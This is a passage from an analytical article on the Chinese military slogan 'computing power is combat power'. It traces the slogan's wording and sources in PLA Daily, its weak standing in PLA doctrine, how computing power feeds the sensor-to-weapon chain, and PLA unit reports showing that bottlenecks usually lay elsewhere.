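# "Computing power is combat power": a slogan of Chinese intelligentized warfare thought

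## What the slogan says and its standing in PLA doctrine

"Computing power is combat power" (算力即战斗力, *suànlì jí zhàndòulì*) is a slogan from Chinese military thinking about war fought with artificial intelligence. It means that an army able to train and run AI models on a large scale will fight better than one that cannot, so chips and data centres count as sources of military strength alongside ships, missiles and trained soldiers. A related slogan makes the same claim for data. Both belong to a large body of writing on what the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, calls "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争), the next form of war, in which AI is used throughout sensing, decision and action.

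The slogan matters outside China because governments disagree about whether Chinese buyers should have advanced AI chips, and equating computing power with combat power can look like an admission that the chips would serve military purposes. Whether it is one depends on how a Chinese officer would understand the slogan, who has written it, and with what authority.

### Six characters

算力 combines 算, "to calculate", with 力, "force" or "power". It is the ordinary Chinese word for computing power, or compute, which is the capacity of chips and data centres to carry out calculations, including those for training and running AI models. Engineers can measure it in petaflops, each equal to a thousand trillion calculations a second. *织就算力经纬 赋能未来发展* (Zhou Yuan, Li Like and Shao Luwen, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, gives the planned capacity of a civilian data-centre park in Gansu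 province as 108,000 petaflops.

战斗力, a force's ability to fight and win, has no such unit. English translators use "combat power", "combat effectiveness" and "combat capability" more or less interchangeably. Xi Jinping, who heads both the Communist Party and the armed forces, used the word in July 2026, and Xinhua's official English version, *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), translates it as "combat capabilities". PLA theorists usually think of 战斗力 as the product of people, weapons and the way the two work together. It is a property of a whole force and can be observed only in combat or in a realistic exercise.

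The slogan joins its two nouns with 即, a terse, slightly literary word for "is", "amounts to" or "is none other than". The variant 算力就是战斗力 uses the everyday 就是 instead, which changes the register but hardly the meaning. Neither word means "contributes to" or "can turn into", so the blunt English translation is fair. PLA writers use a different verb, 转化为 ("convert into"), when they are explaining how something works rather than urging people on.

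Some of the slogan's appeal is in its sound. Both halves end in 力, as do two other words with great political weight: 生产力, "productive forces", the Marxist term for the labour, tools and knowledge with which a society produces, and 国力, "national power". Deng Xiaoping's 1988 formula that science and technology are the primary productive force gave later writers a template for equating something new with something already valued.

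Civilian writers have repeatedly filled that template with computing power. CAICT's *算力经济发展研究报告* (2025), a government research institute's report on the "computing power economy", calls computing power a "new quality productive force", the current official term for growth driven by advanced technology. Economic Information Daily's *加快万亿级算力网建设 夯实智能经济新底座* (2026) calls it the "key productive force" of the digital economy. The clearest example is a commentary from the city of Chongqing, republished in September 2026 as Shangyou News's *算力也是国力*, "Computing power is also national power". It argues that computing power has followed heat and electricity as what an economy runs on, and has become a measure of how well a country can compete. The commentary is about cheap electricity in western China and the factories that might use it, and does not discuss the armed forces.

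The military slogan appears simply to replace the economists' 生产力 with 战斗力. That is an inference from the wording, since no author has left an account of coining the slogan, but PLA writers certainly use the same template freely. In April 2021 Zhang Dequn, Qiu Bin and Wu Yongliang wrote in the armed forces' newspaper that science and technology had become "core combat power" (核心战斗力). Chinascope's *Theoretical, Strategic, and Operational Foundations of Intelligentized Warfare* summarises in English another article from the same newspaper, which describes advanced military theory as a fundamental source of combat power. If technology, theory, data and computing power can all be called combat power, the word "is" in the slogan cannot mean strict identity. The slogan works as an instruction to give computing power the same attention as a weapon.

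### Who wrote it, and when

The slogan's date of origin is unknown. No dated article with the exact words 算力即战斗力 or 算力就是战斗力 has been found in PLA Daily (解放军报), the armed forces' newspaper, or on its website, China Military Online. There is therefore no basis yet for crediting the phrase to a named officer or a particular issue. The claim about data is easier to trace.

Its clearest dated use is in PLA Daily of 1 April 2021, on the "Military Forum" page, where officers and scholars publish signed essays. In *警惕作战筹划中的“数据风险”*, Xu Zhengzhong and Shi Wenli (2021) imagine a battlefield where machines learn from data, select targets, plan their own actions and strike. They write that there, data creates tactics, data produces "intelligence", and "data is combat power" (数据即是战斗力).

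The quotation comes from a cautionary essay whose title means "Beware of 'data risk' in operational planning". The next sentence predicts that deception over data will grow fiercer and spread from humans to machines, and most of the essay describes ways data misleads commanders. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies sent twice as many reconnaissance aircraft to the Calais area as to Normandy and dropped twice the tonnage of bombs there, so that German analysts counting sorties would draw the wrong conclusion. In the fourth century BC, the strategist Sun Bin had his army light fewer cooking fires each night, from 100,000 down to 30,000. His opponent Pang Juan took this for mass desertion, gave chase and died in an ambush. Xu and Shi explicitly warn against "data-only" thinking. They use the equation to explain why an enemy would bother to poison data, not to claim that whoever holds the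 most data will win.

They also hedge, writing that "to some extent" fighting a war is fighting data. Five years later the newspaper's own editors made almost the same claim, with a similar hedge. On 13 July 2026 PLA Daily began a series on data and the building of combat power, with an editor's note introducing the first report, Sun Xingwei and Cheng Xue's *数据订单* (2026) ("Data orders"). The editors described data as a new strategic resource and a new growth point for combat power. "In a certain sense", they wrote, future war is fighting data, and 数据优势就是制胜优势, "data superiority is winning superiority". This is the nearest thing to the slogan in the newspaper's own voice. It is slightly weaker than the slogan because it equates one advantage with another, meaning that the side with better data than its enemy has the edge. The note opens with a remark by Xi on science and technology as the core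 of national competitiveness, but the sentences about data are the editors' own.

Within a week the same newspaper printed a version that restored the missing step. In a short comment attached to Xu Xiaolong's *“数智参谋”的算法升级了* (2026), a report on a military software team, Gao Liying wrote that the chances of victory depend on how much data a force has, and even more on whether secure, accurate and efficient algorithms can convert it into real combat power. The comment uses 转化为 ("convert into") where the slogan uses 就是 ("is"), and it emphasizes algorithms instead of computing power.

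Computing power is surprisingly scarce in all of this. Zhang Xicheng (2026), in *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先*, a PLA Daily essay of 25 November whose title urges readers to race ahead "on the intelligentization track", calls data the "new ammunition", algorithms the "key to victory" and communication links the battlefield's "lifeline", but never adds computing power to the list. He also comes close to contradicting the slogan's equation of computing power with combat power. Building an intelligent system, he writes, 不等于 ("does not equal") the natural formation of combat power, since a force must still train with the system against a real opponent. A few weeks earlier, PLA Daily's *军规先于算法* (2026) ("Military rules before algorithms") had made the same point from history, arguing that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons did not change war by their technology alone.

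When PLA Daily mentions computing power in 2026, it tends to treat it as equipment. Liu Fang, Zou Zongren and Wang Lingshuo's *锻造可靠高效的“数智新军”* (2026) reports on a base of the Information Support Force, the arm that has run military networks since 2024, and opens with staff who "mobilise computing power" at the start of a drill. PLA Daily's *聚焦“新基建”夯实作战支撑* (15 September 2026) expresses the slogan's idea without using its wording. The article, on "new-type infrastructure" (a category that in Chinese planning includes data centres), argues that as war becomes intelligentized, the centre of gravity in generating combat power is gradually moving towards infrastructure.

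CSBA, a defence think tank in Washington, puts the idea in stronger terms, reporting that Chinese strategists expect future warfare to become an arms race over which state can build the fastest computers. This account supports the view that some PLA authors believe what the slogan says, but it does not supply the missing quotation of the slogan itself. For now, anyone who cites "computing power is combat power" and "data is combat power" as a pair is relying on documents that support only the second.

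### Mechanized, informatized, intelligentized

The slogan is easiest to understand within a scheme that classifies wars by what the winner needs most. Iida Masafumi (2020), in *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト*, a Japanese study of how the PLA sees the military impact of AI, takes the scheme from the 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. The textbook lists three constituents of war: matter, energy and information. In mechanized war, a side wins by using matter and energy to destroy the enemy's people and equipment, so it needs more steel, fuel and explosives. Informatized war (信息化战争) emerged with rapid advances in information and communications technology. Armies now fight with networks, sensors and precision weapons, and the side that finds its targets first and shares what it knows can beat a larger force.

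According to Iida (2022), PLA writers expect commanders and AI to make decisions together in intelligentized war, each making up for the other's weaknesses, while unmanned systems do most of the fighting and people withdraw from the front lines. Humans would remain responsible for strategy and for commanding campaigns. The battlefield would also expand into a "virtual space" that includes the minds of political leaders and commanders.

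This explains why computing power would become a candidate for the decisive resource. Computers in an informatized force mostly carry and display information for people to judge, whereas machines in an intelligentized force do part of the judging themselves, which takes computation. By early 2020, PLA theorists were listing computing power, alongside data and algorithms, among the advantages to build. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, by the American research organisation CNA, finds the same three stressed across Chinese writing. It also finds that most of the writers don't explicitly define intelligent warfare, but describe it as a new stage of war resting on AI and autonomy, as a combination of human and machine intelligence, or as the use of AI in every military task. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi 2025) uses a narrower definition, the use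 of weapons systems based on AI. A force that mainly wanted smarter weapons would need a different amount and kind of computing from one that wanted AI in every headquarters, so the lack of a clear definition makes the slogan vague too.

The idea that combat power will come from a new source predates the formulas of 2021 and 2026, and it came from a more senior figure. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then head of the Science and Technology Commission under the Central Military Commission (the Party body that commands the armed forces), expected AI to change the PLA's "models of combat power generation", according to The Strategy Bridge's *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare* (2017). That phrase (战斗力生成模式) has since become a stock term. The PLA Daily editors used it in their note of July 2026, and Gao used it six days later.

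The PLA is developing the three forms together rather than replacing one with the next. In March 2026 the military commentator Zhang Junshe told Guo Yuandan (2026), in *国防支出首提“智能化”，专家解读：新域新质作战力量是重点*, that the PLA had basically achieved mechanization, had made important progress with informatization, and had only just started on intelligentization. In Zhang's formula for combining them, mechanization is the foundation, informatization takes the lead and intelligentization is the direction. A slogan about computing power therefore describes a goal of the PLA, which still operates mostly in mechanized and informatized ways.

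### Where the slogan stands among PLA texts

In the PLA, a text is more binding the more senior the body that must approve it. The highest are the military strategic guidelines, which set the kind of war the whole force prepares for, and the formal decisions of the Party's Central Committee. Defence white papers come next; they are issued in the government's name but are also written for foreign readers. Leaders' speeches follow, although a speech by Xi can outweigh a white paper in practice, and then come PLA academy textbooks, military journal articles and newspaper essays. (The PLA's operational regulations, which are doctrine in the strict sense, are mostly secret.) In newspapers, an editor's note states the paper's position, whereas a signed essay shows at most that the editors found its author's view acceptable.

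Under its current guideline, the PLA's formal task is still to win informatized wars. In *中國軍事智能化的發展與挑戰* (2024), written for a Taiwanese defence institute, Chai Wen-chung and Hsieh Pei-shiue judged that the PLA might revise its guideline from "winning informatized wars" to "winning intelligentized wars" as Chinese AI advances. Such a change would matter far more than newspaper essays, because the guideline directs training, procurement and organisation.

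In October 2025 the Central Committee adopted its recommendations for the five-year plan that began in 2026. According to Guo, they call for faster "integrated development" of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization, which makes intelligentization one of three processes to advance together.

The government's 2019 white paper listed AI, big data and cloud computing among the technologies entering military use at growing speed. It described warfare as still moving towards informatized war, and said only that the first signs of intelligentized war were showing (初现端倪, "on the horizon" in the official English). The October 2026 PLA Daily article on military rules and algorithms used the same cautious phrase, despite seven years of rapid progress in AI.

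**Xi's speeches.** At the Party Congress in October 2022, Xi promised that the PLA would study the characteristics of "informatized and intelligent warfare" and speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities (Hudson Institute translation). The most recent high-level statement came on 30 July 2026 at a Politburo study session on military modernization, where Xi spoke after a lecture by Sun Zheng of the Central Military Commission's strategic planning office. Xinhua's *强化政治引领 深化创新发展 高质量推进国防和军队现代化* (2026) reports that Xi called for wider military use of unmanned intelligent technology, further work on the "network information system", and the gradual construction of an "intelligentized military system" (智能化军事体系). It does not mention computing power or data.

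Xi did mention combat power (战斗力), calling it the fundamental aim of modernization and the standard for testing it. His sentence, like the slogan, puts the term at the end, after the verb "is". By that standard, a new data centre or model must be shown to make the force fight better; owning it is not enough. An officer could quote both Xi and the slogan in the same speech, but if the two conflicted over a budget, Xi's sentence would take precedence.

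On 10 March 2026 Zhang Xiaogang, spokesman for the military delegation to the national legislature, set out four uses for that year's increase in defence spending. As Guo reported, the first named intelligentization alongside mechanization and informatization, which no earlier statement of spending priorities had done. The other three were joint operations and new kinds of forces; weapons, defence research and logistics; and political training and personnel. None of the four mentions computing power. Some of the money may well buy it, under research or intelligentization, but Zhang's list doesn't show how much.

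The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defense University, treats intelligentization as the direction in which informatized war is developing. This is close to the white paper's position, argued at greater length. Nothing links the slogan to the book. Such textbooks matter because the officers who later write regulations study them, but they are works of scholarship and do not bind commanders.

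The slogan and its relatives therefore rank near the bottom of the scale. The most authoritative documented source for the data version is a signed newspaper essay, and for its softened form, an editor's note. The computing-power version has not been documented even at that level. The same themes also appear in morale and outreach material. In May 2025, the PLA's National University of Defense Technology released a "Song of Data", whose singers stand "at the crest of the data tide", in the university's *《数据之歌》，他们用“数据”书写强军* (2025).

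The idea still matters despite its low rank, because the leadership has openly adopted and funded the aim of an intelligentized force, which will need a great deal of computing power. But the leadership has not endorsed the claim that computing power is combat power, and it has left open how much of the PLA's future strength should come from computing power rather than from data, algorithms, training or people.

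## How computing power and data are supposed to become combat power

PLA theorists describe a chain of steps that turns computing power into combat power. Sensors gather data, networks carry it, computers run algorithms on it, a commander or a machine decides, and weapons act. Each step depends on the ones before it. On this view, an army needs computing power, but buying more of it may change nothing if another step is failing.

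Li Wei and Zhao Zipeng (2020) describe the whole chain in *打造未来作战优势链路* ("Forging a chain of advantage for future operations"), a signed essay in PLA Daily of 11 February. They name four advantages a force should build: data for detection, computing power for assessment, algorithms for decision, and a control system for weapons. The order roughly follows the OODA loop, the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that each side tries to complete faster than the other. Computing power belongs mainly to the orienting step, although the algorithms used in the deciding step could hardly run without it.

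Their essay proposes a design for a future force and reports no tests or measurements. It is hard to establish how much of the design has been built. Nouwens (2025) concludes in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that nobody can accurately quantify how far the PLA has integrated AI into its current forces.

### From sensor to weapon

Li and Zhao call informatized war a war with people "in the loop" and intelligentized war one with "data in the loop" (数据在回路中). The difference is whether people or machines do most of the work of cleaning the data, searching it and recognising patterns in it. Their usage is broader than that in Western debates about autonomous weapons, where a "human in the loop" is a person who must approve each attack. Once machines do most of this processing, the first contest is over control of data, which would come from satellites, drones, ocean monitoring,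 timing signals and other sources, all fitted into one frame of time and position.

More computing power lets a force sort through more of what its sensors collect, but it can't replace an observation that nobody made. For example, someone has to measure a bridge before a computer can plan a route across it. Sun and Cheng mention that units request data as mundane as corrections to the load limits of bridges and the height of trees in a forest.

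The network step also uses computing power. *战场一张网 万物可“智联”* ("One battlefield network"; Li Yue, Liu Qi and Jia Qilong, 2026) presents the ideas of Yin Hao, a communications researcher at the Academy of Military Sciences. Yin's network links sensors, command posts, weapons and supply units. When a user requests something, the network calculates the best route for the data, and when part of it fails, the surviving routers jointly calculate a detour. Engineers would put learning software into terminals, routers and management equipment, so each would need some processing capacity. Without it, people would have to find the fault and reroute the traffic. If the link stayed down, a data centre of any size would not receive the data it needs to analyse.

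For the assessment step, Li and Zhao propose "cloud storage + cloud computing + cloud intelligence", meaning pools of storage and processors that many users reach over a network. The cloud would connect scattered records in different formats, recognise what is in images, text, sound and signals, and forecast what might happen next. The case for computing power is most direct at this step, because without enough of it, material goes unread or analysts look only at a sample that may not be representative. Pooling also lets a small unit use a large machine, but the unit then depends on its link to that machine.

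At the decision stage, Li and Zhao expect algorithms to find connections that a human planner would not reach by logic, and to improve by practising on simulated contests until they grow from "childish" to mature. This practice takes a lot of computing power, because the program has to play through the same problem again and again. However much computing power a force has, the practice helps only as far as the simulation resembles the real enemy. Li and Zhao describe the algorithms as aids to decision, so a commander still has to accept or reject their advice, which also takes time. A commander who can't see why a machine recommends something has good reason to hesitate. Another PLA Daily essay, from May 2021, warned that AI systems are full of "black boxes" whose behaviour people cannot predict.

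At the end of the chain, Li and Zhao would connect data centres and supercomputers to command systems and weapon controls, so that plans reach the weapons before or during an operation. The drill that Liu and colleagues describe follows the same order on a smaller scale. Staff call up computing power, load data and analyse it online, and then distant guns fire and aircraft take off. Without guns or aircraft within reach, the force can't influence the battle, however well it understands it.

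### Infrastructure or every step

In the autumn of 2026, PLA Daily gave two rather different sources for this strength. Its September article named new-type infrastructure, which it divided into information, integrated and innovation infrastructure. In Chinese government planning, the first covers communication networks and data centres, the second covers digitally upgraded older systems such as transport and power grids, and the third covers research facilities. On this view, a country builds much of its force's strength years before a war.

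PLA Daily's *浅析AI赋能机理* (2026) ("A brief analysis of how AI adds capability"), published on 3 November, starts from operations instead. It argues that AI is changing how wars are won and strengthening every step of an operation, and that understanding how this happens has become the key to gaining an advantage. The two articles are compatible, since using AI at every step requires infrastructure, but they imply different spending priorities. A planner persuaded by the September article would build data centres, while one persuaded by the November article would also want processors and software in places that data centres can't reliably reach.

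Neither article's emphasis matches the slogan exactly, and an essay printed between them comes close to rejecting it. In that essay, *军营理论热点怎么看2026丨怎么看加快先进战斗力建设*, Long Xingang, Yin Yanxi and Sun Chan (2026) agree that combat power is becoming intelligence-led and data-driven. But they insist that "advanced combat power" never comes from one element alone and requires renewing and fusing them all, including military theory, technology, the organisation of forces into a system, and people. They write that war is ultimately a contest of military talent, even if it looks like one of steel and silicon. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, from the American research organisation RAND, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) also highlight integration as the key to the PLA's goals.

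### Training, headquarters and the drone

"Computing power" covers at least three military uses, and a force can be rich in one and poor in another.

Training means building an AI model from data. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks in a data centre with a lot of electricity and cooling. Most training happens before a battle, and a delay of a day seldom matters. The result is a file that the owner can copy as often as it likes. A force short of training capacity will have weaker models, or will be slow to update them when an enemy fields new equipment.

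Running a trained model is called inference. A headquarters might use it to sort images, summarise reports or compare plans. Inference takes fewer chips than training a large model, but the answers have to arrive while they are still useful. Because demand comes in bursts, a headquarters with enough computing power for an average day may still fall behind in the first hour of a war.

A model on a drone or vehicle has to run on a small, light processor that doesn't get very hot and shares a battery with motors and radios. If the link to headquarters is slow or jammed, the drone or vehicle can't send everything back for analysis. The May 2021 essay listed edge computing, the processing of data close to the sensor, among the technologies becoming important for following events on the battlefield. The important measures here are how much useful work a chip does per watt and how small engineers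 can make a model before its mistakes become intolerable.

A national total is a very poor measure of the computing power available for this last use. A thousand drones, each with a processor capable of a tenth of a petaflop, would together have 100 petaflops, less than a thousandth of the capacity planned for the data-centre park in Gansu. Doubling the fleet's processors, or losing all of them, would barely change the national total. A drone that has lost its link also cannot use spare capacity in Gansu.

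National totals are an uncertain guide even to what data centres can do. Zhou and colleagues report that China's installed capacity for AI computing at the end of March 2026 was two and a half times that of a year earlier. But a manager at a hub in Zhengzhou told them that less than half of its network's resources had been in use before better scheduling filled the spare capacity. These facilities are civilian, and the total does not show what share, if any, the PLA could use.

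Total computing power can help a drone in one indirect way. Engineers can train a large model in a data centre, then use its answers to teach a much smaller model that fits on a small chip. Ample training capacity can therefore improve a drone's software, but it doesn't provide the chip, the battery or the drone itself.

### A worked example

An invented example shows when more computing power produces more of what a commander wants. Sensors send a headquarters 1,000 images a minute, and one processor can analyse 600 of them. The software marks 2% of the images it analyses as showing a possible target. Officers can check 15 marked images a minute.

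| Processors | Images analysed per minute | Possible targets found | Targets checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 20 | 15 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 20 | 15 |

With one processor, 400 images a minute go unexamined while the officers have time to spare. Computing power is the limit, so the slogan is a good guide to what the headquarters should buy. A second processor raises the output by only a quarter, from 12 checked targets to 15, because the officers reach their own limit once the machines have analysed 750 images.

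A third processor would not raise the output, because the two already installed can handle every image that arrives. Five possible targets a minute are already going unchecked, so the headquarters would do better to train more officers. If they could check 20 targets a minute, the output would rise to 20, and after that only more images would raise it further. If the sensors then sent 2,000 images a minute and the officers could check 40 targets, two processors would be too few and the slogan would be right again. If a bad link let only 500 images a minute through, even the first processor would be partly idle and the output would fall to 10.

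A defender of the slogan could fairly reply that the spare processor could run a better model. Some of the 20 marked images will be false alarms, and a more accurate model would produce fewer, so the officers' 15 checks would find more real targets. This is probably the best argument for adding computing power beyond the point where the queue of images disappears, but it depends on a better model being available.

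The headquarters could also have the machine check the targets. That would remove the limit of 15, but only because a commander had decided to rely on the machine's results, and any errors would pass straight to the next step. Checking targets also does not by itself make the force fight better, which is Xi's test.

### Whose computers are faster

The strongest version of the idea is a race for the fastest computers, which CSBA attributes to Chinese strategists. The argument starts from the shrinking length of the OODA loop. The PLA Daily essay of May 2021 put the loop at about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, about three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. By the 2020 fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, according to the essay, drones were finding and striking targets almost simultaneously.

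If the cycle keeps shrinking, people become the slowest part of it, and an army that wants to go faster has to give more of the work to machines. If both sides do this and their sensors and weapons are about equal, the remaining difference is how fast their machines compute. Li and Zhao describe the goal as trapping the enemy in an endless loop of observing and orienting. By the time the slower side understands the situation, the situation has changed, so that side never reaches a useful decision.

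I̶t is a coherent argument, but the figures give it less support than they seem to.

The paper gives no source for these figures and doesn't define where a cycle begins and ends. Taken at face value, they show the cycle shrinking from three days to ten minutes by 2003, years before deep learning became practical. Better communications, precision weapons and continuous surveillance are likelier causes than faster AI. An armed drone shortens the cycle partly by carrying the sensor and the weapon on the same aircraft.

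Faster computing also shortens only the time spent on calculation. If calculation takes two minutes of a ten-minute cycle, even an infinitely fast computer would leave the eight minutes spent moving data, making decisions and waiting for a weapon to arrive.

Long and colleagues give an example that is hard to reconcile with the strong claim, although they don't present it that way. They praise Iran's Shahed-136 drones, which cost $20,000 to $50,000 each, for repeatedly getting past Patriot missiles that cost up to $4 million each. They credit the drone's low price above all, along with its small size, its resistance to jamming and the difficulty of identifying it, none of which requires a large data centre.

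The Chinese scholars Jia Zifang and Wang Dong take a more moderate position in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (2020), a journal article on AI and the form of war. They treat current AI as a tool that processes data by definite rules. They argue that it improves individual units, makes unmanned ones cheaper, allows forces to work as loose networks without a fixed centre, and speeds up the OODA loop. Yet they conclude that the outcome is still informatized war, now fought with intelligent units. On their account, faster computing is a real advantage, but there is no reason to expect it to override all other advantages.

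### Attacking the chain

If computing power is a source of combat power, an enemy gains by taking it away. According to the May 2021 essay, intelligentized warfare will lead to countermeasures such as information jamming, data deception and contests between algorithms. Xu and Shi had given a similar warning about poisoned data the month before. False data is especially dangerous to a force with plenty of computing power, because its machines will spread the error faster and to more people.

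An army can also cut users off from a data centre, without attacking the centre itself, by destroying the communications links between them. PLA Daily's *智能化战场倒逼网信体系“韧性重塑”* (2026), an essay of 16 November on making military networks more resilient, opens with media reports that Russian forces had destroyed a series of Ukrainian Starlink ground stations and other communications equipment.

Data centres are large and fixed in place, and they use a lot of electricity. According to Zhou and colleagues, China's computing centres used almost as much power in 2025 as two Three Gorges dams generate in a year, so the chain that Li and Zhao describe also depends on the power grid. The effect of an attack would depend on what the centre was doing. Losing a training centre would delay the next model, but existing copies of the current one would keep working. If a headquarters lost its servers, the effects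 would begin within minutes unless another site could take over.

Spreading processors across many vehicles and small sites makes the force harder to cripple, which fits Jia and Wang's view that networks without a fixed centre survive better. But each small site can run only a small model, so the force loses some of the advantage of a large shared cloud. A force preparing for attacks on its computing may still choose to spread it out, accepting weaker models because they keep working when the links are down.

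## What PLA reports and critics say about the limits

In 2026 PLA Daily printed several long reports on units that run military networks and supply data, most of them in the Information Support Force. The reporters describe what went wrong as well as what the units fixed, so readers can often tell which step in the chain failed, and it was rarely computing power.

### Links, habits and missing data

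The data team that Sun and Cheng visited belongs to the Information Support Force. Ten years ago its main job was updating paper maps and its telephone hardly rang, but recently one engineer took more than ten calls in a morning. Callers wanted data for next month's training, or a three-dimensional map sooner than planned. An air force staff officer asked the team to mark the weakest part of a building, and a duty room wanted several screens merged into one. To keep up, the team works overtime with other departments. The main shortages seem to be skilled people and fresh measurements.

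The same team remembers a joint exercise in which a drone gathered valuable data but couldn't send it back. Because it had no network connection, staff had to wait for it to land, pull out the memory card and load the data into a computer. By then the chance to act had gone. Drones now send their data back in flight.

Liu and colleagues describe a system on a navy warship that took several minutes to load and update its combat data. An engineer from an Information Support Force base found that the data were passing through too many nodes. A faster processor on the ship would still have had to wait for the data. The engineer and two soldiers tested ways of caching the data (keeping copies close to the user) and cut the loading time by more than half. Other units have since adopted the technique, which has reportedly fixed nearly a hundred slow systems.

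The base had more trouble with people. It was building a cloud platform for the entire armed forces, and one unit held back for fear that a new network interface would make its systems incompatible. The base spent three months on standard interfaces and adapter software before data could flow. At another unit, the person in charge asked why outsiders should take over "our resources". Liu and colleagues explain that many users thought of storage devices as their private plot and of data as family property. This lack of trust limited sharing, which can leave one unit short of computing power while another's machines stand idle.

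Sometimes the data did not exist. A mock battle stopped because nobody had live information on a piece of equipment's condition, and a unit moving between regions had to halt and replan its route because it lacked terrain data.

The most serious failure appears in Zhang Dapeng, Wang Shimeng and Li Lei's *在数智云端“铺路架桥”* ("Paving roads and building bridges in the digital cloud", 2026), a report on an Information Support Force unit in the Karakoram mountains. Several of the unit's stations had scored "excellent" in every subject when tested separately. In a combined exercise, station A lost its link and nobody at station B knew. Station C's equipment raised an alarm while station D was still waiting to be notified. One link was down for more than 20 minutes before anybody noticed, and the exercise directors ruled that the unit had lost.

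The unit then installed automatic switching to backup lines and a single platform that monitors all its equipment. The platform needs some computing power to plan routes, but the unit lost the exercise because nobody was watching the network as a whole.

### When computing power came close to being the limit

Xu Xiaolong's report on a military software team describes the most likely case of a real shortage of computing power. In a 2025 exercise, drone images, radar signals and data on soldiers' movements reached a command post at the same time and overloaded the system meant to display the situation. More processors might have helped, but staff were also exporting images, converting them to another format and re-entering them. The engineer responsible solved the problem by breaking this process into steps and improving the algorithms at each one, and Xu mentions no new hardware.

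The team's other failures had little to do with speed. A large model it trained on public data ran simulations quickly, but its estimates of the area that weapons could cover were badly wrong. Accuracy improved once the team switched to training records and field surveys with exact coordinates and times. The model also misinterpreted ordinary military terms such as "coordination" and "suppression". A program for allocating transport produced plans that did not meet units' needs until its developer spent several days travelling with a supply unit and learned to allow for weather, vehicle type and the load each soldier carries. The team won't use ready-made large models, because its data are secret and a hidden back door could be disastrous.

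Li Jianwen's report on a "dedicated data pool", *“专属数据池”为部队打赢注入强劲动能* (2026), comes closer to the slogan than the other reports do. Li writes that the pool efficiently converted data and computing power (数据算力) into a real ability to win. The verb is again 转化为. In most of the work he describes, engineers spent months with the units in an exercise, learning how they command and allocate forces. The same organisation had left yellowing maps, handwritten reports and old disks unused in a warehouse for years.

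Du Jiyong, Liu Weibin and Song Zhifeng (2026) state the shortage of computing power most plainly. In *找准智能化条件下数据治理着力点*, a PLA Daily essay of 13 October on data governance, they write that the force must make up a shortfall in computing capacity as the volume of data explodes. They argue that how well it schedules its computing directly affects how fast it can interpret intelligence and reach decisions.

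Their remedy is largely to make better use of a shared pool of computing power. The pool would expand during exercises and emergencies, and at quiet times its idle capacity would go to training models and testing tactics. Urgent command tasks would get the fastest links, planning would run on lightweight inference software, and analysis that could wait would run in batches. They also suggest exploring 算力即服务, "computing power as a service". The term shares its first three characters with the slogan but comes from the cloud industry, where it means processing that users draw on as needed.

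One of the essay's five parts covers computing. The others cover old records that no model can read, incompatible formats, units that keep data to themselves, and tools too complicated for front-line troops. Du and colleagues give no figures, so it is hard to say which of these problems harms the PLA most. Still, their essay is good evidence that some PLA Daily contributors regard computing power as scarce.

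### What these reports can prove

PLA Daily publishes reports like these to instruct and encourage its readers. Many have the same plot, in which a setback leads to late nights, a solution and a grateful commander. The reporters conceal the names of most units, identify few systems and give few measurements. They typically give a figure such as "more than half" without the exact starting time or the number of trials.

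The reported failures are easier to believe than the reported fixes, because an army newspaper has little to gain by inventing a lost exercise. They are decent evidence that such problems occur, but not of how common they are. The choice of stories is also biased. Sun and Cheng were opening a series on data, so they focused on problems with data. Liu and colleagues wrote during a political campaign to give officials a "correct view of achievement", and stories of units giving up private interests for the common good support that campaign's message.

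For the same reason, the fact that these reports almost never mention chip shortages is weak evidence that the PLA has enough chips. An engineer and two soldiers can shorten a data route during a voyage, which makes a good story, but they can't fix a shortage of processors. Reporting one would also show foreign governments that their export controls were working.

Liu and colleagues also report that the base misjudged its own success. It logged requests for support in a ledger and worked until every entry was closed, but when staff later telephoned the units, they often heard complaints about slow handling and tedious procedures. The base now counts a request as finished only if the result is useful, prompt and well received by the troops who asked for it. Readers of PLA Daily cannot check the base's account with those troops.

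### What units are acquiring

Contract notices would be stronger evidence than newspaper reports because they can identify the product, the buyer and the price. The reports give only a rough idea of what units have been acquiring or building: a shared cloud platform, a database of equipment and terrain, drones for surveying, and software to manage networks. All of these need hardware, but much of the effort the reporters describe goes into labelling data, agreeing on standards and adapting old systems.

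Du and colleagues hint that some of the money is wasted. They want a review of data sources before any AI project is approved, so that units stop duplicating systems or building ones that fit their data badly. New systems would have to meet common standards from the start, and engineers would convert old ones in batches, the most urgent first. Under rules like these, a unit with the budget for a powerful machine could still fail to get approval because it had no suitable data.

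Writing from Taiwan in December 2024, Chai and Hsieh judged that American technology restrictions and other factors would keep China behind the United States in military AI in the short term. But they expected the PLA to make up part of the difference by concentrating on particular fields or combining existing equipment in new tactics. The PLA could become more dangerous this way without first catching up in computing.

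### Objections from Chinese writers

The October 2026 PLA Daily article *军规先于算法* says technology alone has never changed war, and credits organisation, tactics and command instead. Zhang Xicheng makes a similar point about the present. He writes that some units have received their new equipment but still plan and command by old habits, using intelligent platforms as if they were fighting a mechanized war. Where data don't flow and trained people are missing, he writes, even advanced equipment amounts to scattered "technological ornaments".

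PLA Daily's *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026), an essay of 3 December on command skills and algorithms, says algorithms are better than people at fast calculation, recognising patterns and handling masses of information. It leaves understanding complicated situations, making value judgements and bearing final responsibility to people. A commander who accepts this division of work can still want much more computing power, but can't expect it to make up for poor judgement.

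Two essays published on the same page of PLA Daily on 7 May 2020 raise the possibility that extra computing may not help at all. Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei (2020), in *管控好智能化风险* ("Managing the risks of intelligentization"), warn of poisoned data, as Xu and Shi did a year later. They point out that breaking into the enemy's systems is normal in war. They also expect AI systems from several sides to complicate the battlefield and make accidents and errors more likely.

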